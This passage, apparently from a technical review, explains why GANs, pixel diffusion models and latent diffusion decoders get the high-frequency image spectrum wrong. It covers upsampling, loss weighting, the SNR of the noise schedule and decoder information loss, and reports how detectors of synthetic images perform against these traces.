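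One experiment changed the strength of various high-frequency bands in 1,000 real photographs and fed the results to StyleGAN's trained discriminator. The discriminator's average output hardly changed unless the altered band was very wide. In a second experiment, the training set was a single 16-by-16 checkerboard. A standard GAN failed to reproduce it, but the same generator succeeded once a small classifier of radial spectra contributed to the discriminator's score. The failure in that case therefore came from the training signal and not the generator, the reverse of what Khayatkhoei and Elgammal had concluded.

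Li, Xia and colleagues (2021) reported almost the opposite problem in *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training*. They studied a discriminator trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures. It scored real photographs lower when their high frequencies came from generated images than when they came from other photographs. They argued that discriminators are too sensitive to high frequencies, which hinders the generator from learning the content. Filtering high frequencies out of both real and generated images before they reached the discriminator improved one GAN's FID on CelebA by 42.5%.

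### Changing only the last upsampling step

By 2021 there was evidence that three parts of the system contributed to the high-frequency errors. In *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection*, Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung (2021) tested the effect of upsampling on its own. They changed only the generator's last upsampling step, because earlier layers work on grids too coarse to hold the highest frequencies.

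The main experiments used three GANs (DCGAN, LSGAN and WGAN-GP) with identical architectures but different training objectives, all producing 128-by-128-pixel faces. They tested 13 versions of the last upsampling step in each GAN's generator. One was the original transposed convolution. The other 12 enlarged the grid by inserting zeros, nearest-neighbour filling or bilinear interpolation, and combined each method with four filter arrangements. Three of these arrangements had a single layer of 3-by-3, 5-by-5 or 7-by-7 filters, and the fourth had three layers of 5-by-5 filters. Within each GAN, the discriminator, the objective and the rest of the generator stayed the same.

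For each of the 39 combinations, Chandrasegaran and colleagues compared the average radial spectrum with that of real images over the last quarter of the frequency axis. All 15 versions that inserted zeros, including the three originals, showed a discrepancy in this range. Of the 24 versions that used interpolation, 22 avoided it. Larger filters and extra layers did not remove the discrepancy in the versions that inserted zeros.

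The pattern held in most of the follow-up tests:

- On photographs of bedrooms, both kinds of interpolation again gave realistic tails in all three GANs.
- In an autoencoder that rebuilt 512-by-512-pixel faces, the versions with interpolation matched the real spectrum and those with zero insertion did not.
- In StarGAN, which edits existing photographs, bilinear interpolation worked but nearest-neighbour filling did not.

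These results refute the claim that convolutional generators inherently get the tail wrong. They also weaken the claim that either of the other two proposed causes is enough to produce a flat tail. The successful versions had short filters on the same 128-by-128 grid, so their responses were subject to the same correlations, and they learned from the same type of discriminator.

Chandrasegaran and colleagues trained Dzanic's tail-based classifier on faces from the original GANs, and it detected fewer than 1% of the faces from any version with interpolation.

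Chandrasegaran and colleagues judged the match by eye and only at the highest frequencies, so a version that passed could still have peaks or errors elsewhere in the spectrum. They also say that changing the last step won't always work. The results don't explain why the learned filters failed to remove the artifacts of zero insertion, although in principle they could have. Interpolation may have succeeded simply because it suppresses high frequencies, which are weak in photographs.

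In DCGAN and LSGAN, every version that combined zero insertion with new filters had a better FID than every version with interpolation, so a developer choosing by FID alone would have picked a generator that gets the high-frequency end of the spectrum wrong.

Chandrasegaran and colleagues also examined the published code for Durall's spectral term and found that it supplied no gradient from the spectral error and only rescaled the generator's loss. The code also used nearest-neighbour filling and three layers of 5-by-5 filters in the last step. That step gave a realistic tail without any spectral term in LSGAN and WGAN-GP, but not in DCGAN. Much of the improvement that Durall and colleagues credited to their new objective probably came from the new layers.

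### Testing the generator alone

A GAN's generator and discriminator change together during training, so it is hard to tell which one causes an error. Schwarz and colleagues therefore tested each one separately in 2021.

One experiment tested the generator without the discriminator. Each of ten images was paired with a random code, and the generator learned to reproduce each image from its code by minimizing the squared error at every pixel. The experiment compared generators that had similar numbers of parameters but upsampled in different ways.

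One set of ten images consisted of faces. The other was artificial, and each of its images had two equally strong bumps in its radial spectrum, one near 10% of the maximum frequency and one near 80%. High frequencies are nearly always weak in photographs, so it's hard to tell whether a network gets them wrong because they're high or because they're weak. The artificial images separate these two explanations because their high-frequency bump is strong and the region between the bumps is weak.

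The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of the reconstructions in decibels. Higher is better, and each 10 dB increase means a tenfold reduction in squared error.

| Upsampling | Two-bump images | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Bilinear interpolation | 21.1 | 34.9 |
| Nearest neighbour | 30.7 | 40.9 |
| Zero insertion | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Sub-pixel convolution | 38.6 | 42.3 |

On the two-bump images, the generator with bilinear interpolation learned the low-frequency bump first and never reproduced the high-frequency one well. With nearest-neighbour upsampling, the generator learned the high-frequency bump late. With zero insertion or sub-pixel convolution, it learned both at about the same speed, so convolutional generators have no general difficulty with high frequencies. Zero insertion had about 1/56 of the squared error of bilinear interpolation. However, zero insertion and sub-pixel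 convolution both left a large error at the very highest frequency, which is characteristic of a checkerboard pattern.

### Why a squared-error loss leaves the checkerboard

A generator can have the lowest pixel error and still have a badly wrong spectrum. The reason is Parseval's theorem, which relates squared error in pixels to squared error in the spectrum. For a row of $N$ pixels with target $x$ and prediction $\hat x$,

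$$\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}|\hat x(n)-x(n)|^2=\frac1N\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}|\hat X(k)-X(k)|^2$$

The training loss depends on the absolute error at each frequency, however large that error is relative to the correct value. In a photograph 1,024 pixels wide whose power follows $1/f^2$, the longest wave has 512 times the magnitude of a wave at the Nyquist frequency. Omitting the Nyquist wave, or adding a false one of the same size, therefore increases the loss by no more than a 0.2% error in the longest wave's magnitude would. So training mostly corrects the strong, low frequencies, and a faint checkerboard can remain.

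Schwarz and colleagues then added a second loss that compares the logarithms of the radial spectra:

$$\mathcal L_S=\frac1R\sum_{r}\big[\log \hat S(r)-\log S(r)\big]^2$$

A difference of logarithms depends only on the ratio $\hat S/S$. Doubling the correct power therefore gives the same loss at every frequency, whether the correct value is one or one million. A checkerboard adds power where the target has almost none, so the ratio and the loss are both large.

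Adding this term removed the false peak at the highest frequency for both zero insertion and sub-pixel convolution. The upsampling layers had not changed, so the learned filters could already have removed the checkerboard, but training without the term had not pushed them strongly enough to do so.

The new term helped much less with bilinear interpolation, which removes most of the high frequencies before they reach the next filter. A filter can only strengthen or weaken frequencies that reach it, so missing high frequencies are harder to correct than excess ones.

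### Testing the discriminator alone

To test the discriminator, Schwarz and colleagues replaced the generator with ten grids of freely adjustable pixels, each matched by a label to one of ten real images. The discriminator learned to tell each grid from its real counterpart, and its gradients changed the pixels directly. Any remaining error was due to the training signal, because such a grid can represent every frequency equally well.

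On the two-bump images, the low and high bumps appeared in the pixels' spectrum at about the same rate, whichever downsampling method the discriminator used. The errors in the spectrum were between the bumps, where the real images had little power. Discriminators thus have trouble with weak frequencies, which in photographs are the high ones.

Errors confined to weak frequencies may be hard to correct because, by Parseval's theorem, they alter the pixels only slightly, and a discriminator's output usually changes little when its input does. Many GANs, including those that Schwarz and colleagues trained, also penalize the discriminator's gradient to discourage sharp responses to small changes, which probably makes these errors even harder to correct.

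Distinguishing high frequencies from weak ones also resolves much of the conflict between the earlier experiments. Chen and colleagues altered high frequencies in large photographs, where they are extremely weak, and the discriminator hardly responded. Khayatkhoei and Elgammal moved most of the power to high frequencies, and the discriminators guided the generator well. In the small images that Li and colleagues used, the high frequencies may be of intermediate strength. Under a $1/f^2$ law, the power at the Nyquist frequency is 1/256 of the power at the longest wavelength in a 32-pixel image, and about 1/260,000 in a 1,024-pixel image.

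Chen and colleagues were nevertheless right that downsampling damages the training signal. On faces, discriminators with downsampling led to reconstructions with visible artifacts and a PSNR of 24.2 to 25.5 dB, while a plain fully connected network, which doesn't downsample, reached 28.1 dB.

### Repairs in full GAN training

The diagnosis points to giving the generator a better signal about weak frequencies. Researchers tried several ways of doing so, and none fully succeeded.

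Jung and Keuper (2020), in *Spectral Distribution Aware Image Generation*, objected that Durall's spectral term pulls every image toward one average spectrum, although the spectra of real photographs vary. The FFHQ faces, for example, fall into two distinct groups by their power at the highest frequencies. When Jung and Keuper trained with the term, two of five runs collapsed, meaning the generator produced only a narrow range of images.

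Another approach adds a second discriminator, which receives only the radial spectrum and learns to tell real spectra from generated ones. It has a single layer with fewer than 800 parameters for a 1,024-pixel image. The generator can then match both the average and the variety of real spectra.

The results were good on small images and weaker on large ones. Jung and Keuper retrained simple spectral classifiers on the output of each version of DCGAN. At 64 by 64 pixels, accuracy (50% is guessing) was 89% for the unmodified GAN, about 80% with Durall's term and just under 60% with the spectral discriminator. At 256 by 256 pixels, it was still about 90% with the spectral discriminator and close to 100% with Durall's term. FID stayed nearly the same with the spectral discriminator but became much worse with Durall's term.

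Chen and colleagues used their classifier of radial spectra more indirectly. The classifier gives generated images with unrealistic spectra extra weight in training, but no gradient passes through it, so the generator gets no information from it about how to change those spectra. This weighting improved StyleGAN's FID on FFHQ from 4.40 to 4.06 and brought the average spectrum closer to the real one, but errors remained in its corners.

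Schwarz and colleagues compared these methods on the same GAN, a reduced version of PG-GAN. They trained a classifier to tell real images from generated ones by the slope and level of the spectral tail, so lower accuracy means a more realistic tail. For 64-pixel faces, accuracy was 72% without repair and 62% with the spectral discriminator. It was 73% both with Chen's reweighting and with training on wavelets, which split an image into frequency bands. For 128-pixel cats, accuracy was 88% without repair, 77% with reweighting, 74% with wavelets and 62% with the spectral discriminator, but every repair made the FID worse.

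Applied to StyleGAN2, which was then the leading GAN, the spectral discriminator gave mixed results.

| Training images | Classifier accuracy, before and after | FID, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Cats, 256 pixels | 92% → 80% | 6.5 → 8.4 |
| Dogs, 512 pixels | 92% → 66% | 7.4 → 12.1 |
| Faces (FFHQ), 1,024 pixels | 99% → 94% | 2.8 → 3.1 |

The tail of the spectrum improved most for the dog images, which also lost the most quality, because the generator corrected the spectrum largely by altering the backgrounds. The face images kept their quality, but the peak at the highest frequency remained.

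Jung and Keuper had reported a clearer improvement for StyleGAN2 on the same faces. The results differ partly because Jung and Keuper took the logarithm of each image's spectrum before averaging, while Schwarz and colleagues averaged first. Averaging first gives more weight to images with unusually strong peaks, and the peak stood out only with this method.

A radial spectrum also gives too little information to guide a generator well, because it omits phase and direction. In the test with free pixels, Schwarz and colleagues gave the extra discriminator the full two-dimensional Fourier transform. With average pooling in the main discriminator, this raised the PSNR on faces from 31.6 to 53.9 dB, an almost perfect reconstruction. But the extra discriminator was a fully connected network, which is practical only for small images. A convolutional version can handle larger images, but it reached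 only 27.5 dB because it had to downsample too.

### Which explanations hold up

Upsampling is only part of the reason GANs get high frequencies wrong. It accounts for the kind of error a generator starts with. Zero insertion tends to put too much power at the highest frequencies, and interpolation too little. But the final error also depends on training, since a better loss removed the checkerboard pattern without any change to the upsampling. Training leaves the error in place when the affected frequencies are too weak to have much effect on a pixel loss or a discriminator.

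Weaker forms of the other two explanations are compatible with this account. Correlations within short filters can make precise corrections harder on large grids, though they don't force the spectrum's tail to be flat. Downsampling degrades what the generator learns from the discriminator but doesn't hide strong high frequencies.

StyleGAN2's generator uses bilinear interpolation, which should leave too little power at the highest frequencies, yet its spectrum rises there. A weak training signal can explain why training doesn't remove this peak, but not what causes it.

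## Why do diffusion models struggle with fine detail?

Images from diffusion models that work directly on pixels have almost none of the regular spectral peaks found in GAN images, but many have too little power at high frequencies. These models usually learn without a discriminator, so researchers have looked for the cause in the noise, the training loss and the network design.

### Noise hides fine detail first

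To make training examples, developers mix a clean image $x_0$ with random noise:

$$x_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-a_t}\;\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise drawn independently for each pixel. The number $a_t$ falls from almost 1 at $t=1$ to almost 0 at the last step, usually $t=1{,}000$, so $x_t$ goes from a nearly clean image to nearly pure noise. Generation runs through the steps in reverse.

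The Fourier transform of a sum is the sum of the transforms, so the same equation holds at each frequency. Like sensor noise, the added noise has the same average power at every frequency. If the transform is scaled so that this power is 1, and $C(f)$ is the average power of photographs at frequency $f$, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is

$$\mathrm{SNR}_t(f)=\frac{a_t}{1-a_t}\,C(f)\;\propto\;\frac{a_t}{1-a_t}\cdot\frac{1}{f^{\alpha}}$$

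With $\alpha=2$, a pattern 16 times finer has a signal-to-noise ratio $16^2=256$ times lower at every step. For example, when a pattern that repeats every 64 pixels still has 16 times the power of the noise, one that repeats every 4 pixels has only a sixteenth of the noise's power.

In *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models*, Falck, Pandeva and colleagues (2025) found that after the first of 1,000 noising steps on CIFAR-10, the signal-to-noise ratio was about 10,000 at the lowest frequencies and about 3 at the highest.

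Many recent models use a variant called flow matching, which mixes image and noise as $(1-t)x_0+t\varepsilon$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1. *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (2026) gives the corresponding ratio as $\frac{(1-t)^2}{t^2}C(f)$. The time factor is again the same at every frequency, so fine detail still disappears first.

Diffusion models generate fine detail last. In *Rethinking Diffusion Model in High Dimension*, Zheng and Zheng (2025) explain that this happens because the network can copy any frequency that is still stronger than the noise but has to predict the rest. Among the frequencies it has to predict, the lower ones are easier and contribute more to a squared-error loss. Early steps settle the layout of the picture, and the finest texture depends on the last few steps.

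### Ten generators trained on the same bedrooms

*Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes* (Ricker, Damm and colleagues, 2022) compared five GANs with five diffusion models, all trained on bedroom photographs from the LSUN scene dataset at 256 by 256 pixels. Differences between the spectra of their images are therefore unlikely to come from the subject matter.

The GANs were ProGAN, StyleGAN, ProjectedGAN, and two versions that add noise to images during training, Diff-StyleGAN2 and Diff-ProjectedGAN. Four of the diffusion models worked on pixels: DDPM, its successors IDDPM and ADM, and PNDM, which needs about a twentieth of the usual sampling steps. The fifth, LDM, was a latent diffusion model.

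Ricker and colleagues converted 10,000 images from each generator to greyscale and averaged the spectra of their noise residuals. All five GANs had strong artifacts, mostly regular grids. The four pixel diffusion models had almost none, while LDM had a visible but weaker grid, probably from its decoder.

The absence of a grid is surprising because the networks in these pixel models also contain upsampling layers. Ricker and colleagues suspect that adversarial training explains the difference, since LDM's decoder was trained with a discriminator and the pixel models were not. Repeated denoising may also help. Each step receives the full-size output of the previous one and can remove false patterns in it, whereas a GAN generates the image in a single pass.

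Four of the five GANs (all but Diff-StyleGAN2) also had raised power at the highest frequencies of their radial spectra. All the diffusion models tended to have too little power toward the high end, most clearly DDPM, IDDPM and ADM.

### What goes wrong in the last steps

Ricker and colleagues followed ADM through its 1,000 denoising steps to find when the shortfall arises. At each step, they compared the average spectrum of 512 unfinished images with that of 50,000 real photographs. The difference between the spectra began to shrink around $t=300$ and was smallest at $t\approx10$, about ten steps before the end. In the remaining steps, power at high frequencies fell below the level in real photographs.

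Stopping at $t=10$ would not solve the problem. The images there still contain visible noise, whose flat spectrum can hide missing detail because a power spectrum doesn't distinguish noise from texture. When Ricker and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the unfinished images, the images near $t=10$ were no harder to recognise as synthetic.

A second comparison avoids this ambiguity by measuring the unfinished images against real photographs with the same amount of added noise. The spectra matched for most of the process, but near the end the network removed too much high-frequency power.

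Ricker and colleagues attribute this to the training loss, a weighted sum of squared errors over all the steps:

$$L=\sum_t w(t)\,\mathbb E\,\big\|\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big\|^2$$

Here $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise. One choice of weights comes from probability theory. It maximizes a lower bound on the probability that the model assigns to real images:

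$$w(t)=\frac{\beta_t^2}{2\sigma_t^2(1-\beta_t)(1-a_t)}$$

where $\beta_t$ is the variance of the noise added at step $t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the matching reverse step. With DDPM's original noise schedule and $\sigma_t^2=\beta_t$, the weight is 0.5 at $t=1$ but only about 0.0055 at $t=500$, some 90 times smaller.

Models are hard to train with these weights, so DDPM gives every step a weight of 1. This produces good-looking pictures but gives the last steps much less relative weight. Those steps are also the hardest, because so little noise remains that the network has trouble separating it from real detail.

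IDDPM and ADM add the theoretical loss back, multiplied by 0.001, and their spectra were closer to those of real images than DDPM's were. That supports the explanation, though the models also differ in other ways. Ricker and colleagues did not retrain one model with several weightings, which would have been a more direct test.

Squared error can also cause a shortfall in a well-trained model. As Zheng and Zheng explain, the best prediction under this loss is the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. Averaging blurs any detail whose position is uncertain. If a wave's strength follows a bell curve, the average retains only a fraction of its power:

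$$\frac{\mathrm{SNR}}{1+\mathrm{SNR}}$$

Averaging keeps half of a wave's power when its signal-to-noise power ratio is 1, and 9% when the ratio is 0.1. DDPM's sampler adds fresh noise after every step except the last, which restores variation that the averaging removed. The last step outputs the average itself, so the weakest waves come out too faint. A sampler that takes fewer, larger steps makes its last jump from a noisier image, so it should lose more power.

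Measurements support this. Ricker and colleagues found that more sampling steps reduced the shortfall and made the images harder for a simple classifier to recognise. DDIM, a sampler that adds no fresh noise, needed fewer steps to produce an accurate spectrum. *Enhancing Frequency Forgery Clues for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2025) also reports that the gap between diffusion images and photographs grows with frequency, and that more steps reduce it.

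The version of ADM trained on ImageNet is an exception, with too much high-frequency power rather than too little. Ricker and colleagues point out that its developers probably used 250 sampling steps for ImageNet and 1,000 for LSUN. But in Ricker and colleagues' own experiment, fewer steps made the shortfall worse, so the step count alone is a poor explanation for an excess. They suspect that the size of such errors depends heavily on how each model was trained.

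### Detecting images without a grid

Ricker and colleagues also tested three existing detectors, trained mainly on GAN images, on the same ten generators. The table gives the results for the best one, which was trained on ProGAN images.

| Generator | AUC | Detected at a 1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Five GANs (average) | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| DDPM | 96.5% | 39.1% |
| IDDPM | 94.3% | 25.7% |
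| ADM | 77.8% | 5.2% |
| PNDM | 91.6% | 16.6% |
| LDM | 96.7% | 42.1% |
| Five diffusion models (average) | 91.4% | 25.7% |

The detector's AUC on diffusion images averaged 91.4%, but at a 1% false alarm rate it missed about three quarters of them. JPEG compression lowered its average AUC by 15 percentage points on diffusion images and by only 1 point on GAN images.

However, diffusion images do contain traces that detectors can use. Ricker and colleagues trained new detectors, each on 39,000 real images and 39,000 images from a single generator, and each recognised its own generator's images almost perfectly. The detector trained only on ADM images caught more than 90% of the images from every other diffusion model at a 1% false alarm rate.

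Detectors transferred better from diffusion models to GANs than the other way around. At the same false alarm rate, a detector trained on all five GANs caught 26.34% of diffusion images, while one trained on all five diffusion models caught 94.26% of GAN images. Ricker and colleagues suggest that GAN images have strong marks of their own, which a detector learns at the expense of fainter ones. In their view, diffusion images lack those marks, so a detector trained on them has to learn faint traces that GAN images share. But the diffusion training set included LDM, whose grid resembles a GAN's, and this may explain some of the transfer.

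The faint traces are hard to find with simple methods. Ricker and colleagues trained logistic regression, a basic linear classifier, on small greyscale crops and their frequency coefficients. With the input that worked best for each generator, accuracy averaged 90.9% for GANs and 63.1% for diffusion models. For ADM it was 54.7%, little better than guessing. A shortfall that is clear in an average over thousands of images may therefore not help much in judging a single image.

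### Noising every frequency at the same rate

Falck and colleagues propose another cause of the shortfall, in the mathematics of a single reverse step. DDPM's sampler assumes that, given the current noisy image, the possible values of the slightly cleaner one follow a Gaussian distribution. If $y_t$ is the value at one frequency after $t$ noising steps, Bayes' rule gives the true distribution:

$$q(y_{t-1}\mid y_t)\;\propto\;q(y_t\mid y_{t-1})\,q(y_{t-1})$$

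The first factor describes the added noise and is Gaussian. When that noise is small compared with the natural spread of $y_{t-1}$, the first factor is narrow and the second is almost constant across it, so their product is nearly Gaussian. When the noise is relatively large, the second factor determines the product's shape, which need not be Gaussian.

Falck and colleagues give an example in which $y_{t-1}$ is always close to −1 or 1, with equal probability, and the step adds noise with a variance of 4. If $y_t$ is 0, the earlier value is still equally likely to be near −1 or 1. A Gaussian with the correct mean peaks at 0, where the earlier value almost never lies.

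High frequencies in photographs are prone to this error because their values vary little and DDPM adds the same amount of noise to every frequency. Falck and colleagues measured the mismatch on CIFAR-10 with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For the first noising step, the divergence was 0.00031 at a low frequency and 0.018 at a high one, nearly 60 times as much. These small errors can accumulate over many steps.

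Their alternative, EqualSNR, adds noise in proportion to the average power of photographs at each frequency. $C(f)$ then cancels out of the signal-to-noise ratio, leaving $a_t/(1-a_t)$ at every frequency. Coarse and fine patterns therefore disappear at the same rate and return together during generation. With EqualSNR, the divergence was 0.00010 at the low frequency and 0.00013 at the high one.

To test the output, Falck and colleagues trained a classifier like Dzanic's on the high frequencies of each image's spectrum. Its accuracy was 62% to 65% for DDPM, depending on the width of the frequency band, and about 52% for EqualSNR. At low frequencies, the classifier did little better than guessing for either method.

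Overall image quality changed less. The table gives the FID after 1,000 sampling steps, using the better of two noise schedules for each method.

| Training images | DDPM | EqualSNR |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 pixels | 13.9 | 13.6 |
| CelebA faces, 64 pixels | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| LSUN churches, 128 pixels | 20.1 | 19.8 |

Falck and colleagues describe EqualSNR and DDPM as on a par, though EqualSNR was worse on faces. On artificial images of 46 to 50 white dots on a black background, which consist entirely of fine detail, EqualSNR produced the right number of dots, while DDPM produced too many.

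These experiments don't prove that the Gaussian assumption caused the original shortfall. EqualSNR also changes the loss, dividing the squared error at each frequency by $C(f)$ so that weak frequencies count as much as strong ones. The experiments also used an adaptation of DDIM as the sampler, which doesn't draw from a Gaussian at each step, although Falck and colleagues argue that DDIM has a similar problem.

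Describing images by their frequencies can't produce the benefit by itself; only weighting the frequencies differently alters the result. *Exploring the Design Factors of Pixel-space Diffusion* (2026) proves that this change of coordinates leaves training exactly the same if the network's inputs and outputs remain pixels and the noise and loss are equivalent.

EqualSNR also shows that diffusion models can work without generating coarse structure first. When Falck and colleagues tried generating fine detail first, training failed despite many attempts. Their largest images were only 128 pixels wide, so the results may not apply to modern generators. *FREPix* (2026) applies a related idea to flow matching, splitting images into low- and high-frequency parts with separate noising schedules.

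### Pixel-space transformers in 2026

Pixel diffusion has recently become competitive with latent diffusion again. *WaiT for the Signal* (2026) credits much of this to JiT ("Just image Transformers"). JiT cuts an image into large patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and represents each patch as one list of numbers. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, processes these lists, and a final layer turns each one back into pixels.

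The shortfall persists in JiT, a diffusion transformer that generates pixels directly. In *Rethinking the design space of Vanilla Pixel Diffusion Transformers*, Mukhopadhyay, Mai and colleagues (2026) found that images from a version with 953 million parameters had 6.69 decibels less high-frequency power than real ImageNet photographs, or about 21% as much. The missing power was mainly between 0.5 and 0.7 cycles per pixel, a range that contains only diagonal detail. Training the network to predict a learned mixture of image and noise, instead of the clean image, left the shortfall almost the same at 6.63 decibels.

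Generated images can also lack power at frequencies that include horizontal and vertical detail. *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the slope of the radial spectrum for DeCo, a text-to-image model. The exponent $\alpha$ was 2.59, against about 2.19 for real photographs, so DeCo's power relative to a photograph's falls by about 24% with each doubling of frequency. Adversarial training reduced the exponent to 2.24.

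Researchers disagree about the cause. In *Balancing Frequencies and Pixels in Flow Matching*, Degeorge, Couairon and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to the pixel-based training loss, which low frequencies dominate because they are stronger. In their JiT-type model, the shortfall in power grew toward the Nyquist frequency and reached nearly 60%. By the end of training, low-frequency power had reached the right level, but some high-frequency power was still missing.

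As a remedy, Degeorge and colleagues start training with a loss on Fourier coefficients that compresses large errors with a logarithm, then gradually return to the pixel loss. This gave the lowest error in both the low and high bands and improved the FID of a large model from 2.21 to 2.13. The frequency loss worked better than the pixel loss early in training but worse later. They suggest that the frequency loss ignores phase, but their formula subtracts complex coefficients, so phase does affect it.

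*CSFlow* (2026) also changes the balance between frequencies to follow the sensitivity of human vision. In a fine-tuned JiT, this reduced the spectral error by 33% to 51% at middle frequencies but by only 6.2% at the highest, where human vision is less sensitive.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues suspect the architecture instead. JiT has no layers that process neighbouring pixels within a patch, so one final layer has to produce all the texture. PixelDiT, another pixel-space transformer, has a separate pathway for individual pixels and did not show the shortfall. But such a pathway isn't always enough, because DeCo also has a separate decoder for detail and still showed the shortfall.

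Attempts to repair JiT suggest that both the architecture and the loss matter. Training for 5% longer did not improve the spectrum, and retraining only the final layer had a negligible effect. Adding a small convolutional module, which combines neighbouring pixels, helped a little when trained with the ordinary losses. With a discriminator's training signal added, the module reduced the shortfall to 1.29 decibels. Greater size alone did not remove the problem, since a text-to-image model with 13 billion parameters still lacked power between 0.5 and 0.7 cycles per pixel, though the gap appeared smaller.

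## What trace does the decoder of a latent diffusion model leave?

The decoder of a latent diffusion model turns a compressed code into pixels. The code is too small to store fine texture and sensor noise, so both are weaker in the image than in a photograph. The decoder's upsampling layers also add power at a few regularly spaced frequencies.

Both effects also appear in reconstructed photos, which are real photographs that researchers have passed through the autoencoder without generating any content.

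### Why the code loses fine detail

The autoencoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 shrinks each side of an image by a factor of eight and keeps four numbers at each position of the smaller grid. Those four numbers represent an 8-by-8 block of color pixels, or 192 values, so the compressed version is 48 times smaller than the image.

Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, prove that under certain assumptions the decoder's reconstruction of an image can't have more high-frequency power than the original. Let $x$ be the original, $z$ its code and $\tilde x$ the reconstruction, and let $X$ and $\tilde X$ be the Fourier transforms of $x$ and $\tilde x$.

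1. Many slightly different photographs share the same code. If the decoder outputs $c$ for all of them, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb E\big[\|x-c\|^2\mid z\big]=\mathbb E\big[\|x-\mathbb E[x\mid z]\|^2\mid z\big]+\big\|c-\mathbb E[x\mid z]\big\|^2$$

The decoder can change only the last term, which is zero when $c$ is the conditional mean (the average of all photographs with that code).

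2. The Fourier transform is linear, so the best output at each frequency is also an average: $\tilde X(f)=\mathbb E[X(f)\mid z]$.

3. The law of total variance splits the variation among photographs into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(X(f)\big)=\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb E[X(f)\mid z]\big)+\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Var}(X(f)\mid z)\big]$$

The first part is the variance of the reconstructions. The second is the variation that remains among photographs with the same code.

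4. Averaging leaves the overall mean unchanged, so the same split applies to power. The second part can't be negative, which gives

$$S_{\tilde x}(f)=S_x(f)-\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Var}(X(f)\mid z)\big]\;\le\;S_x(f)$$

Suppose a wave is equally likely to have a strength of +1 or −1, so its power is 1. If the code makes one sign 75% likely, the best output is +0.5 or −0.5, which has a power of 0.25, so 0.75 is lost. If the code contains no information about the sign, the best output is zero and the wave disappears.

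The loss of sensor noise is the first effect described here that singles out high frequencies. Nebioglu and colleagues model a photograph as a scene plus random sensor noise, and assume that the code captures the scene but is nearly independent of the noise. The decoder therefore outputs the average of all possible noise patterns, which is zero. Sensor noise is strongest relative to the scene at high frequencies, so its loss is most noticeable there.

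A second version of the proof covers fine texture. Detail that is twice as fine takes four times as many coefficients to describe. If the code can hold only a fixed amount of information, each doubling in fineness cuts the maximum share of the detail's power that the code can preserve to a quarter. This version assumes that the coefficients are normally distributed and that the code has few bits for each of them.

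### How real decoders depart from the proof

Developers usually train these decoders with a perceptual loss and an adversarial loss in addition to squared error. The perceptual loss compares features that an image-recognition network extracts from the original and reconstructed images, and the adversarial loss comes from a discriminator. Nebioglu and colleagues argue that the perceptual loss does little to restore sensor noise, because the features are largely insensitive to it.

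The adversarial loss is a bigger problem for the proof because it rewards plausible texture, even when it is wrong. In the example above, the decoder could output +1 three quarters of the time and −1 otherwise, instead of always 0.5. The wave would then have the correct power of 1, but the average squared error would double from 0.75 to 1.5. The version of the proof for fine texture has an extra term for such invented detail, and if that term is large, the proof no longer guarantees any loss of power.

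The assumption that the code is independent of the noise is also only approximately true. The inequality applies to averages over many photographs, so a single reconstruction may gain power at some frequencies.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Order within Chaos* that the decoder acts as a low-pass filter because it is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a small change in the code can change the image only by a limited amount. This doesn't follow, because a decoder could add the same checkerboard to every image and still be Lipschitz continuous.

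Measurements so far suggest that real decoders lose detail. Lin and colleagues passed real photographs through an autoencoder and found that the exponent $\alpha$ of the radial spectrum rose from about 2.19 to 2.48, while power above 0.25 cycles per pixel fell by about 37%. Images from two latent text-to-image models had even higher exponents, 2.54 for SANA and 2.72 for PixArt-α, so the diffusion process probably loses some detail as well.

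The decoder also limits how much fine detail the diffusion process can restore. When Lin and colleagues made small changes to PixArt-α's latent code, the high frequencies of the decoded image changed 3.5 to 11 times less than when they made equally large changes directly to pixels. Adversarial training restored fine detail in a pixel diffusion model, but not in PixArt-α or SANA while their decoders stayed fixed.

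The autoencoder tends to make larger errors on photographs with more fine detail. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, Nebioglu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between a photograph's high-frequency content and the autoencoder's error. The correlation was almost the same for SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, and for FLUX.1, whose latent code has 16 numbers at each position instead of four.

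The same study also examined photo-response non-uniformity, a faint fixed pattern caused by small differences in sensitivity between the pixels of a camera's sensor. Forensic analysts use it to link a photograph to a particular camera. Editing a photograph with a latent diffusion model destroyed this pattern, even in areas the edit was meant to leave unchanged.

### Peaks that match the enlargement factor

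A decoder enlarges the latent code through a series of upsampling steps, and upsampling copies a grid's average to regularly spaced frequencies. The resulting peaks in the image's spectrum should therefore depend on how much the decoder enlarges the code.

Corvi and colleagues tested for a decoder trace in 2023 as part of a study of 15 generators: five GANs, two autoregressive models with visual decoders, three latent diffusion models and five other diffusion models. They averaged the residual spectra and autocorrelations of 1,000 images per source. One comparison used three similar latent diffusion models.

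| Training images | Enlargement per side | Peaks at multiples of | Pattern repeats every |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 4 times | 1/4 cycle per pixel | 4 pixels |
| CelebA-HQ (faces) | 4 times | 1/4 cycle per pixel | 4 pixels |
| LSUN churches | 8 times | 1/8 cycle per pixel | 8 pixels |

The first two models had peaks in the same places although they were trained on very different images, which suggests that the architecture causes the peaks.

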